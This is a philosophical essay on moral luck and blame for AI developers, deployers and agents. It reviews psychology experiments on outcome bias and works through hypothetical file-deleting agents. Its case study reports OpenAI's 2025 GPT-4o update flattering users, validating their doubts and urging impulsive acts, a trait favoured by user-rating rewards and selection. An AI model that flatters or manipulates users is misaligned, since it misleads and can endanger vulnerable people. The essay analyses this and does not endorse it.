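Hartman adds that morality is unfair in several other ways. Luck affects what people are responsible for, whether they become good or bad, and whether their lives go well. It can leave a faultless driver feeling tainted after killing a child who comes out of a pile of leaves. It also gives some people extra duties, such as apologising to a victim's family. The second owner has 300 apologies to make and the first has none, whichever of them deserves more blame.

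These examples show that luck affects much of moral life, but someone could accept all of them and still think that deserved blame should be an exception. Hartman's argument about the five women is more damaging because it challenges people who already allow some luck to affect blame. But he concludes only that fairness gives no good reason to reject luck in results while accepting the other kinds. There might be other reasons, such as the ones Demirtas gives.

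Swenson has tried to explain why fairness would rule out only luck in results. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice comes across a drowning child and has a 90% chance of completing a rescue. She would deserve 10 units of praise for rescuing the child and 90 units of blame for not doing so, which makes her expected score 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. Claire walks along the same river and meets nobody, so her score is also zero. Neither woman's circumstances give her an unfair advantage, and Alice ends up deserving praise only because of how she acts.

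Differences in results come from something other than the person's own conduct. The two owners took the same risk, and their results differed only because of what was in a folder. Swenson's idea would give the usual position the principled distinction it needs, but it works only if praise and blame balance exactly in every situation anyone might face. Hartman doubts that praise and blame come in such precise amounts.

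### Harm as evidence of carelessness

Norvin Richards has another explanation for why people blame the second owner more. Observers rarely know exactly what someone intended or how careless they were, and a bad outcome is some evidence of both. People then mistake stronger evidence of blameworthiness for greater blameworthiness.

Suppose that half of all shops are careless with their files, and that 4% of careless shops and 1% of careful ones lose something important in a given year. A customer who knows only this should think a shop 50% likely to be careless. If she hears that it has lost its orders, she should think it 80% likely, because careless shops account for four in every five losses. She now has better reason to blame the owner, although the news doesn't change how the owner behaved.

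AI agents can leave a fuller record than most human assistants. The logs might show what the employee typed, which permissions the owner granted, when the shop last made a backup, and whether anyone opened the warning about deletions. If the logs show the same missing backups and unopened warning at both shops, the customer can be almost certain that both owners were careless. The loss of the second owner's orders is then no further evidence against her, so Richards's view gives the customer no reason to blame her more than the first.

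Any difference in blame that remains also becomes harder to explain away. Judith Jarvis Thomson considers two equally negligent drivers, Bert, who causes a death, and Carol, who does not. She writes, in a passage quoted in the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that even knowing how luck entered their histories, she feels no special indignation towards Bert. Not everyone reacts this way. If a customer has read and understood both logs and still thinks the second owner is more to blame, the reason can't be that she is unsure how careful the owners were. Either she is making some other mistake, or she thinks the harm itself matters.

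Logs are seldom complete. They may show that an owner approved a permission after two seconds, but not whether she had thought about it the day before. A bad outcome can be useful evidence about what a log leaves out, if the two are connected. Here, neither shop had a backup, so whether the deletion did any harm depended on what was in the wrong folder. That doesn't indicate how long either owner had thought about the risk.

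### Equal blame, but more to take on

Susan Wolf thinks that people can be equally blameworthy and still have good reason to respond differently to what happened. She describes an unnamed virtue of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences, including consequences one is not to blame for. Wolf compares it to generosity because it involves giving more than justice requires.

The second owner could show this virtue by phoning the customers herself, offering refunds before they ask, and not starting each call by blaming the software. She was no more careless than the first owner, but that would be a poor thing to say to someone whose order she had lost. The first owner should also start making backups, but has no customers to phone.

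Wolf's view explains much of what seems right about treating the owners differently, without rejecting the control principle. Richards makes a similar point about other people's feelings. Parents would find it distressing to meet a girl who had accidentally dropped their baby, even if they knew that nobody could have held on. Richards thinks they ought to feel this way, although the girl does not deserve it. The customers' anger at the second owner may also be understandable without showing that she deserves more blame than the first.

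Moore objects that if people who cause more harm should blame themselves more, there is no good reason to deny that they are more to blame. Wolf can reply that being willing to make amends is different from blaming oneself, since a person can do everything possible for the customers without thinking worse of herself. Darren Domsky's objection is harder to answer. He points out that people judge the unlucky person more blameworthy, as well as wanting her to take more upon herself, and Wolf has to explain that judgement too. She could borrow Richards's explanation, but it covers fewer cases as the logs become more complete.

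Henning Jensen also accepts equal blameworthiness, but he defends unequal treatment because of its effects. Everyone takes some risks, and if people blamed every risk as severely as they blame actual harm, they would demand so much care that nobody could function. But requiring those who cause harm to pay compensation can help restore their integrity. Jensen's argument gives the second shop's customers a reason to demand refunds and the first shop's customers a reason to let the matter go, without implying that the second owner did anything worse.

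### When some harm is nearly certain

If each session carries a one-in-a-million risk of serious harm, a developer should expect about 100 serious harms over 100 million sessions. Luck hardly affects that total if the sessions are independent. If the developer could repeat the release many times, about 95% of the releases would end with between 80 and 120 harms.

The dispute over resultant luck therefore matters much less here. Suppose two developers knowingly release equally risky agents, and one agent causes 93 harms and the other 107. Moore might blame the second developer slightly more, while Zimmerman would blame both equally. They would disagree far more about the shops, where one owner harmed 300 customers and the other harmed nobody. Both philosophers could judge the developers almost entirely by the rate of harm each company accepted, which was largely within its control. Enoch judges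 the coach in a similar way, but the developers are like a coach who makes the same choice in thousands of games and so has a record that closely matches the odds.

A developer is not always at fault for accepting a rate of harm above zero, since hardly any useful product is perfectly safe. Fault depends on what the developer knew, what good the agent does, and how easily the developer could have made it safer. For example, suppose that asking users to confirm deletions takes three seconds and is needed in one session in a hundred. Over 100 million sessions, this would take users about 830 hours in total. If confirmation prevented 90 of the 100 harms, the developer would struggle to justify leaving it out. A developer that never tried to measure the rate would have no better excuse, because it chose to run the agent 100 million times without checking.

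If the developer took every reasonable precaution and 100 harms still followed, it may not be to blame for any of them. But unlike the lorry driver, who had no particular reason to expect that he would kill a child, the developer could have predicted before the release roughly how many harms there would be.

The total is also better evidence than any single accident. If a developer claims a rate of one in a million and 200 harms follow in 100 million sessions, bad luck in independent sessions is not a believable explanation. Either the true rate was higher than claimed, or many of the harms had a common cause. The total can't show whether the developer knew about the problem, so answering Richards's question about how much care the developer took would still require test records and internal messages.

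Some luck remains in how widely people use the agent. Two developers might release agents with the same flaw, and one agent might become a hundred times more popular for reasons neither developer foresaw. It will then cause about a hundred times as many harms. This difference initially looks like resultant luck, but the developer of the popular agent can see its sales growing, and each month it leaves the flaw in place, it accepts the same rate of harm across many more sessions. The longer this continues, the more the extra harm results from the developer's own decisions.

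Even when the total number of harms is predictable, the number of disasters among them can depend on luck. Suppose one harm in a hundred, on average, is a disaster, such as a hospital losing its patient records. A developer expecting 100 harms should expect one disaster, but it has about a 37% chance of having none and an 8% chance of having three or more. Moore and Zimmerman could disagree about two such developers with different numbers of disasters almost as sharply as they do about the shops.

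Zimmerman and Moore could also disagree if the harms all depend on one training run, with a 1% chance of about 10,000 harms and a 99% chance of none, since the total is then a matter of luck again. If two developers take this risk with equal care and only one causes the harms, Zimmerman would judge both developers by the 1% chance and what they did to reduce it. Moore would also count the 10,000 harms against the developer that caused them, if it was at fault for taking the risk.

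## Do people judge the makers and users of AI by outcomes?

Much of the dispute over resultant luck relies on claims about how people ordinarily react to harm. Moore treats people's resentment and guilt as evidence that causing harm adds to blame, and Domsky says that people judge the unlucky person more blameworthy. Psychologists have tested these claims, mostly with stories that don't involve AI. The results depend a lot on whether participants see one outcome or two.

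### One outcome or two

Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, used a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version she returns to find him drowned, and in the other he is still standing where she left him. Each of 196 American participants read one version and rated the mother on seven-point scales. Those who read about the drowning thought her somewhat more blameworthy for leaving her son alone, and thought she deserved much more punishment. The average ratings differed by 0.39 standard deviations for blame and 0.79 for punishment. The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings are spread, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

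Another 95 participants read both versions and rated both mothers. This time 87% gave them the same rating for blame, but only 64% did so for punishment. The pattern was similar with a story about a toymaker who doesn't test paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead. In one version the paint contains lead and three children die. Of 320 people who read both versions, 83% blamed the two toymakers equally and 55% thought they deserved equal punishment.

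Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of resultant luck hardly arises, since most people who compare the two cases don't think the unlucky person is more to blame. However, they asked only how blameworthy the mother was for leaving her son alone. Someone could rate both mothers the same on that and still think one is more blameworthy overall because she is also to blame for a death. The researchers also asked 121 other participants a more general question, about two people who do exactly the same thing in the same frame of mind, only one of whom, by chance, causes a very bad outcome. About three quarters agreed that both were equally blameworthy, which partly answers this objection.

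### Hindsight bias

Outside experiments, people rarely see both outcomes. The second shop's customers know that their orders are gone, and most will never hear about the first shop. So it matters why a bad outcome seen on its own makes someone seem more to blame.

Kneer and Machery had 566 more people each read one version of the bath story, then asked them what the mother had known and how likely an accident had been. Those who read about the drowning put the probability at 59% on average, and the others put it at 47%. The two groups hardly differed about what she had known or believed, but the first group was more inclined to say that she should have believed an accident was likely. In the toymaker story, after the researchers controlled for differences in perceived risk and negligence, the outcome had no significant further effect on blame, though it still affected punishment.

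They attribute the effect on blame to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more likely once we know it happened. Negligence depends on what a careful person could have expected beforehand. It is reasonable to learn from outcomes, since an accident is some evidence that the risk was high, but the mother could not have used that evidence before the accident happened.

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In the main story, a farmer houses fruit pickers near a river that flooded two years earlier, and spends this year's flood-protection money on their kitchens instead. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. Participants who read about the flood thought the farmer had weaker reasons to expect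 a dry year than other participants did, with an effect size of 0.78. This looks like a mistake, because the flood could not change the reasons she had before it happened.

Kneer and Skoczeń also found that about 80% of people who compared two such farmers rated a flood as almost equally likely for both. They take this as evidence that judgements of a single case are biased, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who has read both endings has the same information about both farms and should give the same probability for each, whether or not outcomes are useful evidence.

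The researchers then tried several ways of reducing the effect. The table shows how strongly the outcome affected judgements of the farmer in each experiment.

| What participants did | Effect on blame | Effect on punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Read one outcome | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the risk before learning the outcome | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read two endings and learned which one happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |
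| Read an expert's statement that the risk had been 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Compared two farmers with different outcomes | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Estimating the risk in advance made no statistically significant difference. Reading both endings seemed to reduce the outcome's effect more, especially as the effects in that experiment's comparison group were larger (0.94 for blame and 1.22 for punishment). After the expert's statement, perceived negligence no longer differed significantly between the two outcomes, but blame still did. Some people therefore seem to blame the farmer more because of the harm itself, which hindsight bias alone would not explain. In a second story, about a man who speeds through a junction, the expert's statement reduced the effect less, from 0.52 to 0.40 for blame and from 1.45 to 1.12 for punishment.

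Other researchers have also found that perceived negligence affects blame more than the outcome. Nobes and Panagiotaki (2023) gave 300 people a story in which someone kills a suspected intruder, who turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend. Perceived negligence affected their judgements substantially, and the victim's identity only slightly. In the two studies of a driver in *They should have known better*, the outcome again had little effect on blame, but most participants assigned severe punishment only when the driver was negligent and the outcome was bad. This resembles Nagel's suggestion that people multiply the fault by the seriousness of the outcome, although he was describing blame rather than punishment.

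### When a machine does the harm

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave each of 513 participants one of twelve versions of a story. In every version, Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. The outcome also varies. Either a dry season leaves many people seriously ill, or a rainy one dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.

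Jarvis's knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, and the outcome for only about 0.2%. The figure for the outcome combines effects in opposite directions. When Jarvis didn't know about the pollution, participants blamed the employee and the company more if people fell ill. They tended to blame the robot less in that case, though this difference was statistically significant only when the robot knew, and then only just. One explanation that Stuart and Kneer favour is that, after real harm, people look for a human who is really responsible. The experiment can't confirm this, because participants judged only Jarvis, not the farm that used the robot or whoever built it. Most developers and deployers are companies, so the result for the company may be more relevant to them. Participants judged the company much as they judged the human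 employee.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) reports an experiment that includes a human in charge. It adapts a case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which an autonomous weapon bombs surrendering soldiers and, he argues, nobody can justly be held responsible. The 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, read that a general had sent out an aircraft whose pilot, either a human or an AI system, bombed the soldiers. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, with effect sizes of 0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany, but the AI pilot's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale.

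Participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI system, with effect sizes of 0.58, 0.70 and 0.73 in the same three countries. The average responsibility assigned to the pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions. Participants seem to have shifted some responsibility to the general, but they still held him less responsible for the AI pilot's crime than they held a human pilot for the same crime. Using an AI pilot would therefore expose a general to more blame while sparing the people who would otherwise have flown the aircraft.

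In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had participants rate each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one party more did not force them to blame another less. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system hacks bank accounts to do it. Fifty participants gave the system an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. In a second experiment, when the user told the system to hack the accounts, the user's rating was 87 and the system's was 47.

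In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its security tests. Participants blamed the AI system about as much as before but blamed the user significantly less, even though the user in this version had also left the system unsupervised. They judged this developer about as harshly as one that had run the tests, found the danger and released the system anyway. The similar judgments are surprising because the second developer was reckless, but the user's instructions also differed between the two stories.

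The example closest to the two shops comes from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which 199 Americans acted as jurors and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Each participant judged two of four cases. In one of the four, an AI system deleted a business's data. About 36% of participants gave the system some fault in at least one case. One of them thought the system deserved the most blame in the data case because it hadn't checked with anyone first, and gave the deployer none.

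The researchers then told participants that an AI system can't be legally at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73% of the answers that had assigned fault to the system, some of its share went to the user, the victim or both. Much of this came from people enlarging everyone's share in proportion, but in 27% the user or the victim gained more than a proportional increase. One participant had given 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Without the system, the participant gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user, so the deployer's share fell even though the system's 15% had to be reassigned. Victims could lose money as a result, because their compensation may shrink as their own share of the fault grows.

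Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 seem to vary the outcome while holding fixed how much care a developer, deployer or user took. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), a doctor accepts or rejects an AI system's advice, but the patient comes to harm in every version. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026) gives every participant the same bad legal recommendation and varies only the parts that the AI system and the human reviewer played in it.

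The missing experiment could use the two shops. One group would read about the empty folder and another about the lost orders, with identical logs, and both would rate the developer, owner, employee and agent. Based on the earlier results, the second group would probably be more likely to say that the owner should have seen the loss coming. If Stuart and Kneer are right that harm makes people look for a responsible human, that group might also blame the agent less and the people more.

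### Juries, regulators and the public

If jurors have to decide what a careful developer could have foreseen, hindsight bias will make some of their verdicts unfair. They are especially vulnerable to it because they usually hear cases only after harm has occurred. Suppose a developer measured a risk of one in a million per session and reasonably accepted it. Jurors who have just heard from a ruined customer may think the danger was obvious. Legal training may not prevent this, since Kneer and Machery cite an earlier survey in which outcomes affected how judges assessed a person's state of mind.

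The experiments with an expert suggest a partial remedy. A developer that recorded its test results and risk estimates before release can show jurors what it knew at the time. But it has an interest in making the estimates low, so someone independent would have to check them. Regulators are better placed than jurors because they can assess a company's precautions before anyone knows the outcome and can inspect the first shop as well as the second. If they investigate only after accidents, they may overlook careless companies that have been lucky so far.

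It is uncertain how well these findings predict real trials. Most participants were Americans who answered questions about a short story online and alone. Jurors may hear days of evidence and then argue with one another, which could weaken or reinforce the bias.

Unequal punishment is harder to dismiss as a bias. About a third to a half of participants still favoured it when they compared the lucky and unlucky cases directly. Kneer and Machery point out that punishment may depend on considerations such as deterrence, so a person can want the unlucky owner punished more without thinking her more to blame.

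These results don't settle whether outcomes ought to affect blame. Even if 87% of people blame the two mothers equally, the other 13% could still be right. But the results weaken Moore's argument, because hindsight bias explains part of people's reaction to harm, and that explanation doesn't require the unlucky person to deserve more blame. Moore could reply that he had guilt and resentment in mind, which a seven-point scale may not measure, and that outcomes still had some effect on blame even after an expert had specified the risk.

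## Who is responsible for traits that an agent acquired by chance in training?

Participants in some of those experiments blamed the AI system more than the person using it. But an agent doesn't choose the traits that training gives it, and if a trait depends on the random seed, the developer didn't choose it either. A harmful trait is bad constitutive moral luck for the agent only if people can rightly judge the agent for what it does.

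### Whose luck is it?

A moral agent is something that can deserve praise or blame. A car with a weak brake cable isn't morally unlucky, because nobody judges cars morally. If an AI agent is no more a moral agent than a car is, its traits are a result of what its developer did, so they are part of the developer's resultant luck.

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each train a file agent with the same recipe, data and tests. Only the random seed differs. Alder's model checks what a folder contains before deleting it, while Birch's relies on the folder's name. The tests don't reveal the difference, both companies release their models, and Birch's customers lose files.

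If the tests were as thorough as anyone could reasonably ask, neither company is at fault, and accepting resultant luck gives no reason to blame Birch. If both companies tested too little, Zimmerman would hold Birch responsible for more harm but consider the two equally blameworthy, so Alder could not excuse itself on the grounds that its customers still have their files. Moore would blame Birch more, although the extra blame would depend on a number that an engineer entered arbitrarily.

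After training a model, the developer still has to decide whether to release it. The model's traits result from the decision to train it, but they are also part of the circumstances in which the developer makes this later decision. Suppose an engineer at Birch notices two odd deletions and reports them, and the managers release the model anyway. Alder's managers might also have released their model after such a report, but it did nothing that their engineers could have reported.

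This second difference is circumstantial luck. According to *What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters*, resultant luck affects the thing that people judge, whereas circumstantial luck affects only the situation, and people judge what someone does in it. The paper uses this distinction to defend accepting circumstantial luck while denying resultant luck. Someone who holds both views could blame Birch more than Alder for ignoring the engineer's report, without blaming it more for the lost files. Zimmerman would still blame the two equally if Alder's managers would also have ignored such a report.

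### Could the agent itself be to blame?

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) proposes a definition of responsibility that could apply to current systems. A system controls an action, under this definition, if the action results from the program running correctly. Birch's agent controls its deletions by this standard, since nothing has malfunctioned. But Beckers considers this kind of responsibility weaker than blameworthiness, and his definition doesn't depend on how the system acquired its traits.

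Some philosophers think that how an agent acquired its values matters a great deal to whether it is responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), suppose that engineers have built a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that it might still not be responsible for what it does, relying on a case from Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and prefers a more varied one. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth Ann's values, and Beth then works as hard as Ann and wholeheartedly approves. Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous, although the two now have the same values and would reach the same conclusions on reflection.

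Hakli and Mäkelä think that the robot resembles Beth. Its makers have to give it an initial goal, because without one it would do nothing, not even learn, and it can't get rid of that goal later. This argument avoids a common problem with denying that machines can be responsible. Critics often point to an ability that robots lack, and engineers reply that they will add it to the next model. That reply doesn't answer Hakli and Mäkelä, because adding abilities would not change how the robot acquired its values.

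The dean wanted Beth to change, but nobody at Birch wanted an agent that relies on folder names. Hakli and Mäkelä would probably excuse the agent anyway, because on Mele's account a compelled value need not come from another person. Other philosophers think the manipulator matters. *On the manipulator‑focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) compares two gentle women who each wake up with a killer's values and murder a neighbour. Psychologists implanted Sally's new values, while Natalie's came from a freak electromagnetic storm. Many people would excuse both women, but a view that excuses Sally because someone manipulated her has trouble excusing Natalie.

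Gideon Yaffe gives a reason to distinguish people whose characters were deliberately shaped by someone else from people shaped by misfortune. A manipulator will step in whenever the victim strays from the plan, which leaves the victim with fewer possible lives. Training corrects a model in a similar way, but only for behaviour that affects its score. Birch's model kept relying on folder names because nothing in the scoring discouraged it. On Yaffe's view, the agent might therefore have less of an excuse for this flaw than for one Birch had deliberately trained into it. That seems wrong, since the agent had no more opportunity to avoid one flaw than the other.

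Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, compares designing a machine to covertly manipulating it, which would normally excuse the machine from responsibility. He allows that a future machine might be responsible if its designers influenced it only weakly. A trait that comes from a random seed involves almost no design, but replacing a designer's decision with a random number doesn't give the machine any control.

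In *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck*, Cyr observes that if people are ever responsible for anything, each of them must have been responsible for some first act, as a child. The character behind that act was entirely a matter of luck, because the child had not yet done anything that could make them responsible for their character. Cyr sees no relevant difference between this child and Beth, and concludes that Beth can be responsible too. If Cyr is right, an AI agent with all the relevant mental abilities could be to blame for what it does, whether its traits came from a designer or a random seed. Cyr also thinks that constitutive luck can reduce responsibility, so the agent might deserve less blame than a person who had deliberately made himself cruel.

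Adults can also try to improve their characters, which seems to make them less dependent on luck. But in *The Inescapability of Moral Luck*, Cyr argues that whether they succeed depends partly on luck in circumstances and results. An AI agent whose weights stay fixed after release has much less opportunity even to try.

In *Moral Responsibility* (2025), Mele replies with the case of Mickey, a kind little boy who has never been morally responsible for anything. Manipulators give him a rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he is gleefully unkind to a playmate. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him, partly because he had already learned from the consequences of his behaviour and so had a little control over his old values. This reply might apply to a well-behaved model that further training has made nasty, if the model could learn as Mickey did. It would not apply to a model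 trained from random weights, because that model had no earlier values.

Mele also imagines "minutelings", adult bodies that receive a complete, ready-made psychology and live for no more than a minute. An AI agent that starts each session with the same weights and no memory of earlier sessions is in a similar position. Mele doesn't know whether a minuteling would be morally responsible for its first decision, and it is hard to see what further fact about it would settle the question.

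Derk Pereboom argues from cases of manipulation that nobody deserves blame in the most basic sense. He thinks that manipulated people don't deserve blame, and that they don't differ in any relevant way from ordinary people whose actions have causes beyond their control. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he discusses opponents who excuse the person in some manipulation cases but not in others, and who therefore need to find a relevant difference between the cases. If Pereboom is right, neither Birch's agent nor the people who trained it deserve blame, so his argument can't be used to shift blame from the agent to its developer.

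Calling the agent unlucky also raises a problem. *What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* discusses Oskar Stöhr and Jack Yufe, identical twins born in Trinidad in 1933. Stöhr grew up in Germany and joined the Hitler Youth, while Yufe grew up Jewish in Trinidad and later served in the Israeli navy. It makes sense to say that Stöhr would have been different if he had stayed with his father. Two copies of an existing model that receive further training with different seeds are a little like the twins. But when training starts from random weights, another seed arguably produces a different model rather than a better version of the same one.

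Hartman notes that Zimmerman concedes this limit for people, since asking what someone would have done in other conditions can't remove luck in traits without which they would not be the same person. But Birch would have been the same company whichever seed it had used, so it can coherently claim to have been unlucky.

Blaming an agent might be useful even if the agent doesn't deserve it. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that there is some reason to blame AI systems if doing so keeps enough of the value that blame has between people. They don't think blame can serve as retribution, because current systems plausibly can't suffer from it, but they suggest that it could change how a system behaves. A customer who tells Birch's agent that it deleted the wrong folder may well prevent a second mistake in that session. But the agent's weights don't change,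 so it will keep making the mistake for other customers. A complaint to Birch could lead to a correction for all of them.

### What testing can remove

Birch chose the tests and decided whether to release the model, although it could not choose which trait a seed would produce. Suppose that 5% of training runs produce a model with a harmful trait, and that the tests detect 80% of those models and never reject a sound one. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 produce the trait. The tests detect 40 of these and miss 10, so 960 models pass and are released, and about 1% of them (10 ÷ 960) have the trait. In general, if p is the share of runs that produce the trait and s is the share of those that the tests detect, the share of released models with the trait is p(1 − s) ÷ (1 − ps).

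The company can reduce the risk further with better tests, but a second test helps only if it can catch what the first one misses.

| Tests before release | Harmful models that pass, per 1,000 runs | Released models with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5% |
| One that catches 80% | 10 | 1% |
| Two that each catch 80% and miss different models at random | 2 | 0.2% |
| Two that each catch 80% and miss the same models | 10 | 1% |
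| One that catches 98% | 1 | 0.1% |

Suppose Birch used the test that catches 80%, and no better test was available at a reasonable cost. A third developer, Cedar, used no tests and happened to get a sound model. Cedar took about five times Birch's risk and was at fault, although none of its customers lost anything. Birch's customers did lose files, but if a 1% risk was acceptable for that product, Birch was not at fault. Moore and Zimmerman could agree on both judgments. They would disagree about Birch only if the 1% risk was too high, for instance because the agent managed hospital records and Birch could have afforded the better test.

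A developer can use these figures as an excuse only if it has some idea what they are. It could estimate how much its tests catch by deliberately training models to have the trait and counting how many fail. Estimating how often the trait appears by chance is harder because it takes many training runs, which a developer may be able to afford only with smaller models. Even then, the 80% applies only to traits that the tests look for. Models with an untested trait may all pass.

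Real tests also raise false alarms. If they flagged 10% of sound models as well as 80% of harmful ones, every 1,000 runs would produce 95 false alarms and 40 correct ones. Only 30% of the alarms would be correct, so staff might get used to dismissing them. But a company that released a flagged model without investigating would be accepting a 30% chance that the model had the trait, six times the risk it faced before testing.

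Choosing among several models can increase the risk of releasing a harmful one if the harmful trait makes a model more likely to be chosen. Suppose a developer trains five candidates, each with a 5% chance of being a flatterer, and releases the one that users like best. If users always prefer a flatterer, this way of choosing raises the developer's chance of releasing one from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

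### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 the AI developer OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI faced the same kind of decision as Birch, although ChatGPT was mainly answering questions rather than deleting files. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the updated model as overly flattering and agreeable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

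The tests that could block a release mostly covered answers on high-stakes subjects, such as suicide and health, and direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance. The new version generally did well on the standard behaviour tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Their approval could hardly have served as a safeguard against sycophancy, because people often like being flattered.

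OpenAI did have warnings. Its published guidelines for the model already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Before the release, some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report a clearer warning. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about it. The reporters also found that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. If the employees are right, OpenAI had identified the problem more specifically than its account suggests.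 Even without their testimony, Anthropic's test shows that a company could have checked for the trait years earlier.

Hindsight can make a vague warning look more damning than it was. If OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about most updates, and most of those updates turned out fine, their unease was weak evidence of a problem. The company hasn't said how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Either way, it could have delayed the release long enough to find out what was bothering them.

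OpenAI attributed the trait mainly to the training recipe. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no comparison of different seeds, so outsiders can't tell how often the same recipe would have produced the same trait. If the explanation is right, though, another run would probably have produced a sycophantic model too. OpenAI may not have expected the changes to interact this way, but that was ignorance about its recipe more than bad luck in a single training run.

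The way OpenAI chose the update also left less to chance. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and gave users a handful that had scored well on intelligence and safety. Users preferred a version called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it each day. If flattery helped HH win, the selection process favoured the trait that OpenAI later had to remove.

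What happened to users was still partly a matter of luck. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The cases were not limited to the few days when HH was in use, so we can't tell from them how much harm that version did. Someone who accepts resultant luck would need to know how much before deciding how much blame to add. The missing test and the testers' warning are enough to show that OpenAI was at fault, however much harm followed.

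The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, publicly admitted that the problem, which he called "too sycophant-y and annoying", predated HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose GG over an older version because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Whatever part chance had played in giving GG its sycophancy, the company knew about the trait when it chose to restore the model.

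## When does an unforeseen setting excuse a developer or deployer?

OpenAI knew that GG was sycophantic when it restored that version, so it could hardly claim ignorance. After an accident, developers and deployers more often say that the agent faced a situation nobody had foreseen. Whether that excuses them depends mainly on how precisely they needed to foresee the harm and whether they were at fault for not knowing.

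### Pressure on people and surprises for agents

Two hypothetical developers, Dogwood and Elm, are each about to release an agent that pays invoices. A week before Dogwood's release date, its main rival announces a similar product, and Dogwood's managers skip the last round of tests to release first. Elm sells to a different industry and has no such rival, so it finishes its tests. Elm's managers would have skipped them too if a rival had appeared.

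Dogwood had bad circumstantial luck, because its managers faced a temptation that Elm's didn't. The invoices its agent later receives are a matter of resultant luck for Dogwood, because it has made all its decisions by then. For example, a customer's supplier might change its name halfway through a contract, and the agent might pay the wrong company. That name change would be circumstantial luck for the agent if people could rightly blame the agent.

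Commercial pressure and strange invoices also provide different excuses. Dogwood's managers knew they were skipping tests, so they can only say that the temptation was strong. When an invoice confuses the agent, they can say they had no way of knowing it would.

Zimmerman would blame Dogwood and Elm equally for the skipped tests, because Elm's managers would freely have done the same. Hartman replies with a case about a married couple, Charles and Jan. Charles enjoys gambling but has never been reckless. If he lost his job, he would be so distraught that he would go to a casino and gamble away the family's savings, which would be out of character. He keeps his job, but an angel tells Jan what he would have done, and she blames him for it.

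Hartman borrows Angela Smith's idea that blame is a form of moral protest against the attitude behind someone's behaviour. Jan has no such attitude to protest against, because Charles finds the idea of gambling away his savings repugnant and hasn't even formed a plan to do it if he loses his job. Her blame would bewilder him. Hartman takes this as evidence that Charles is not to blame, or is at least less to blame than a man who really lost the money. He admits that the evidence is not conclusive, since it can be wrong to blame someone who deserves it. The argument also doesn't apply to some other opposing views, such as the view that people are fundamentally to blame only for their characters.

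Unlike Charles, companies often write their plans down. If Elm has a policy of matching any rival's release date even if tests remain unfinished, its managers have made a commitment that others can protest now, and a regulator could find out about it without an angel. If Elm has no such policy, blaming it for skipping tests that it actually finished seems as odd as blaming Charles.

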